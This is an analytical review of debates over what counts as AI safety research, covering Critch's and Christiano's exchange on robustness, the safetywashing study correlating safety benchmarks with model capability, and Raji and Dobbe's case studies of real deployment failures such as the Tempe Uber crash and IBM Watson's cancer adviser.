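Neither of them offered data. If Critch is right, failure rates at release should stay about level from one generation of a product to the next, while products come out earlier. His argument is also stronger for accuracy than for Amodei and colleagues' other goal, a model that detects its own failures. Customers prefer a product that copes with unfamiliar conditions to one that keeps stopping to ask for help, so a company has less reason to pay for failure detection.

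Christiano's other objection concerned the purpose of the field. Critch had pointed out that an AI system performing an operation a million times needs each one to be about 99.99994% safe to have even a 55% chance that none goes wrong. He asked how anyone could confirm that level of safety with a thousand controlled tests when conditions keep changing. Christiano answered that this is basically the problem research on out-of-distribution robustness sets out to solve. He added that many people expect much of the harm from AI to come from behaviour that developers would have recognised as a problem in training. This defends the field's goal well but its published work less well, because Critch's figure allows about one failure in 1.7 million operations, while the best-known benchmarks compare models that fail on a tenth or a third of their inputs.

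### Safety scores that rise with capability

Critch guessed that ordinary progress would take care of robustness. Four years later, *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) measured something close to this. It examined which safety benchmarks make it easy to present an improvement in general capability as an improvement in safety, a practice it calls "safetywashing".

They began with the results of 26 chat models on twelve ordinary tests of knowledge, mathematics and reasoning. They rescaled each test so that its scores had an average of 0 and a variance of 1, and put the results in a table $B$ with a row for each model. Principal component analysis then finds the weighted sum of tests, $PC_1$, along which the models differ most. The capability score of model $i$ is

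$$\text{capability}_i = (B \cdot PC_1)_i$$

This one number accounts for about 71% of the variation among the chat models. It ranges from −7.56 for a very small model, Qwen-1.5 0.5B, to 4.85 for the much larger Mixtral 8x22B.

Next, they compared the ranking of models by capability with the ranking on each safety benchmark, after arranging every benchmark so that higher meant safer. They used Spearman's correlation, which is 100% when two rankings are identical and −100% when one is the reverse of the other. With $d_i$ as the difference between a model's two ranks and $n$ as the number of models,

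$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

If five models rank 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 on capability and 2, 1, 3, 5, 4 on safety, the squared differences in rank add up to 4 and the correlation is 80%. For comparison, the capability tests correlated with each other at 67.5% on average. Ren and colleagues treat correlations below 40% as low.

| What the benchmark is supposed to measure | Benchmark or attack | Correlation with capability |
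|---|---|---|
| Robustness to naturally difficult photographs | ImageNet-A | 97.9% |
| Robustness to tricky or altered text | ANLI, AdvGLUE, AdvGLUE++ | 81.5%, 65.5%, 45.8% |
| Robustness to prompts that make a model break its rules | Three kinds of attack | −28.4% to −42.8% |
| Robustness to small pixel changes chosen by an attacker | PGD | −41.8% |
| Calibration, by Brier score | Language, vision | 95.5%, 98.5% |
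| Calibration, by root mean squared error | Language, vision | 20.1%, 15.2% |
| Scalable oversight | QuALITY, GPQA | 88.8%, 77.7% |
| Not flattering the user | Sycophancy test | −66.8% |
| Lack of knowledge useful for weapons or cyberattacks | WMDP | −81.1% to −87.5% |

Around half of the benchmarks the study examined were closely tied to capability, which for vision models and for calibration means accuracy. These included ImageNet-A and the moral knowledge test ETHICS (82.2% correlation). Hendrycks, the study's last author, had co-written both, so the study doesn't criticize only rivals' work.

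The calibration rows show how much can depend on the choice of formula. The Brier score, where lower is better, is the average squared gap between a model's stated confidence and what happened. For a model that states confidence $c$ and is right with frequency $p$, it splits into two parts:

$$\text{Brier} = (p-c)^2 + p(1-p)$$

Only the first part of the Brier score measures calibration. The second shrinks as accuracy rises above one half. Suppose one model is always 100% confident and right 90% of the time, and another is always 70% confident and right 70% of the time. The first scores 0.01 + 0.09, or 0.10, and the second scores 0 + 0.21, or 0.21. Lower scores are better, so the Brier score favours the overconfident model, even though Amodei and colleagues feared silent failure. Ren and colleagues recommend the root mean squared calibration error, which leaves out the second part. But as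 Ovadia and colleagues pointed out, a useless model can still be perfectly calibrated.

Corruption robustness may have drifted in the same direction. Ren and colleagues write that early researchers proposed metrics that controlled for capability, but that later work moved to ones that didn't. Hendrycks and Dietterich's relative score for ImageNet-C, which subtracts a network's errors on clean pictures, fits the description of the early metrics. Ren and colleagues did not test out-of-distribution detection. They note only that researchers in that area commonly compare methods on the same underlying model, which removes the problem as long as everyone does it.

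### Does a high correlation mean a test isn't about safety?

A safety score can correlate highly with general capability and still measure safety. If newer lifts were both faster and less likely to fall, falls would correlate with speed, but they would still be the right thing for a safety inspector to count. A high correlation does show that the score will probably improve as models get better, so it can help researchers see where extra effort is least needed. Ren and colleagues draw this conclusion too, and advise safety researchers to work on problems that will persist as models grow. Critch made the same argument, but he relied on a guess about incentives where they use measurements.

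The dangerous-knowledge benchmark is a quiz about biology, chemistry and hacking, scored so that fewer correct answers give a higher score. Its score falls as capability rises, and the correlation is about as strong as the positive one for the reading test QuALITY. Yet Ren and colleagues consider it safe from safetywashing, because nobody can improve the score just by building a bigger model. Their method therefore identifies scores that a company could raise without trying to make anything safer, but it doesn't determine what a benchmark is about. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) gives a similar example, in which GPT-5 may count as less safe than GPT-2 because it can produce harmful material, such as weapon designs, that the older model could not.

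The verdict on scalable oversight is the least convincing. GPQA and QuALITY are sets of hard questions, and the correlation uses how many a model answers correctly by itself. An oversight experiment with the same questions measures how much a judge improves with help. If a judge gets 50% right alone and 65% after listening to two models debate, the benefit of oversight is 15 points, which these correlations don't include. But Ren and colleagues also report, citing only two works, that people increasingly use "scalable oversight" to mean rewarding the steps of a model's reasoning to improve its mathematics. If this usage is common, a term that had seemed to keep its safety meaning is being used more loosely too.

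Twenty-six models is also a small sample, and some of them are closely related. By the usual approximation, an observed correlation of 40% among 26 independent models is compatible with a true value from about zero to nearly 70%. This uncertainty matters for the correlations near the cut-off, but not for those above 90%. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (2026), an audit of safety benchmarks for AI agents, shows how much correlations can change as models are added. One benchmark's correlation with a general knowledge test was 85% on the first nine model endpoints and 16% on twenty. An apparent trade-off between two safety benchmarks, with a correlation of −64% across seven models, disappeared with eighteen.

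No direct rebuttal of the safetywashing study seems to have appeared. Perhaps the most useful follow-up is *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026), which covers 56 benchmarks. Tests of the same capability mostly ranked models in similar orders, but safety tests with the same label did not. The paper doesn't blame bad design, since a safety concept may have several dimensions. This fits the earlier results, where the correlation was 98% for one "robustness" test and −42% for another. Readers therefore learn very little from a claim of improved robustness unless it names the test.

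Ren and colleagues don't count how often safetywashing occurs, but they suggest that companies do it for public relations and researchers do it to please grantmakers. They also think that work by well-known safety researchers is automatically labeled as safety research. They mention that Google DeepMind reported one bias test as a safety metric, although the test's creators had included it only for comparison. The models they studied date from 2024 or earlier, and they recommend repeating the measurements as training methods change.

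### Three cases outside the definitions

All of these arguments take the 2016 problems more or less as given. In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited*, Raji and Dobbe (2024) tested the definitions of three of the five problems against real failures. They wrote this short workshop paper at New York University's AI Now Institute, and it cites nothing later than 2020. For each problem, they found deployments that seemed to fit the definition and looked for what it left out.

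The example for safe exploration is self-driving cars, because companies collect data by running unfinished systems on public roads. In March 2018, an Uber test car killed a woman who was crossing a road in Tempe, Arizona. The software had not identified her, and the operator was looking at a phone. Managers could review operators' behavior but rarely did. The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates such crashes, blamed an "inadequate safety culture". The other case is from May 2016, when a Tesla on Autopilot in Florida hit a truck because the system could not tell the truck's white side from the sky. The driver could have overridden the system but didn't. Investigators listed overreliance on automation among the causes, and found that Tesla's monitoring of hands on the wheel did not keep drivers engaged.

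In both cars the safety mechanism was a person who wasn't ready. The 2016 paper and much of the work on detection since then treat asking a human for help as the safe response, but asking does little good if the company has given the person no reason to pay attention.

However, the crashes only loosely match safe exploration, because neither car was trying out actions to learn their effects. Both cars misread what was in front of them, which is closer to distributional shift, a problem Raji and Dobbe did not examine. The companies were the ones exploring, which supports the complaint that the taxonomy covers only faults inside the system. But this doesn't show that the other terms from the 2016 paper would have described these crashes badly.

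Raji and Dobbe's example of side effects is the Netflix Prize, a contest to improve Netflix's film recommendations. The data it exposed led to a lawsuit over subscribers' privacy, and Netflix later cancelled a planned second contest. Raji and Dobbe doubt that the company would have backed down without a law protecting video records. They also point to harm done before a system takes any action: poorly paid workers label disturbing material, developers collect millions of faces for recognition software, and training uses energy.

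Amodei and colleagues set privacy and fairness aside and defined an accident by what the designer intended. Under that definition, a company that knowingly trades privacy for accuracy isn't having an accident. Raji and Dobbe object that a definition based on the designer's wishes favours whoever has the power to design. Critch comes close to this view when he says that externalities matter more than accidents, although he is thinking about extinction and they are thinking about workers and subscribers.

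Their example for scalable oversight is a cancer adviser that IBM built on its Watson system for the M. D. Anderson Cancer Center in Houston, which spent $62 million on it over five years. Privacy law barred Watson from using patient records, so it learned from official guidelines and journal articles, and its advice was often too general to be useful. It also failed to adapt to a new drug approved on results from 55 patients, only four of whom had lung cancer. Doctors revised the lung cancer guidelines, but four cases were too few to change Watson's recommendations. The project closed before any doctor relied on it to treat a real patient.

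Here the 2016 term fits rather well, because the designers couldn't use the real objective and relied on a substitute. Raji and Dobbe also ask whether machine learning suited the job at all, which the term doesn't cover. They note that Watson did better with genetic data, which are consistent and well structured. But their chronology is doubtful. They date the drug's discovery to 2018 and attribute the closure to Watson's rigidity, but the article they cite for the closure is from 2017.

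They conclude from these cases that safety researchers should study mistakes in building and maintaining systems, check their definitions against real failures, and let the people affected help decide what counts as safe. A few hand-picked cases can't show how often such failures happen. The 2016 paper was also a list of research problems for machine learning, and better recognition of pedestrians would probably have prevented the Tempe crash just as well as better management would have. But the cases show that somebody could solve a problem exactly as the paper stated it and still leave people at risk.

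### Facts and words

Critch agrees with Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh that "AI safety" should be a broad term, though they seem to stand at opposite ends of this debate. He defines it as avoiding risks in general, from self-driving cars to superintelligence, and says that using it to mean only the prevention of extinction won't last as the field becomes more popular. He wants a separate term, "existential safety", so that the most extreme risks get attention of their own. His dispute with a robustness researcher would be about priorities, so a definition of safety wouldn't settle it.

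| Question | Kind of disagreement | What would help to settle it |
|---|---|---|
| Does robustness research make products safer, or only bring them out sooner? | Fact | Failure rates at release over several generations of a product |
| Would companies pay for it anyway? | Fact | Company spending on accuracy, and separately on detection and cautious responses |
| Does a given safety score rise with capability? | Fact | The same correlations with current models, and more of them |
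| Did software or management cause the Tempe crash? | Mostly emphasis | Very little, since both contributed |
| Is a classifier's mistake in fog a safety problem? | The word | Saying which sense of "safety" is meant |
| Is a deliberate loss of privacy an accident? | The word, and whose wishes count | An argument about values |

The factual questions are more neglected than the verbal ones. Only the question about capability scores has been measured much in published work, and those measurements cover models that are now old. The verbal questions cause trouble mainly when someone gives money or credit for work called "safety". A grantmaker who offers to fund "safety" can expect applications from people who study how image classifiers perform in fog. Grantmakers can avoid this without settling the definition if they name the accident they want to prevent and a test that would show progress.

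Some of the disagreement would remain even then, because Critch would still prioritize preventing extinction, while Raji and Dobbe would still prioritize the people whom existing systems already harm.
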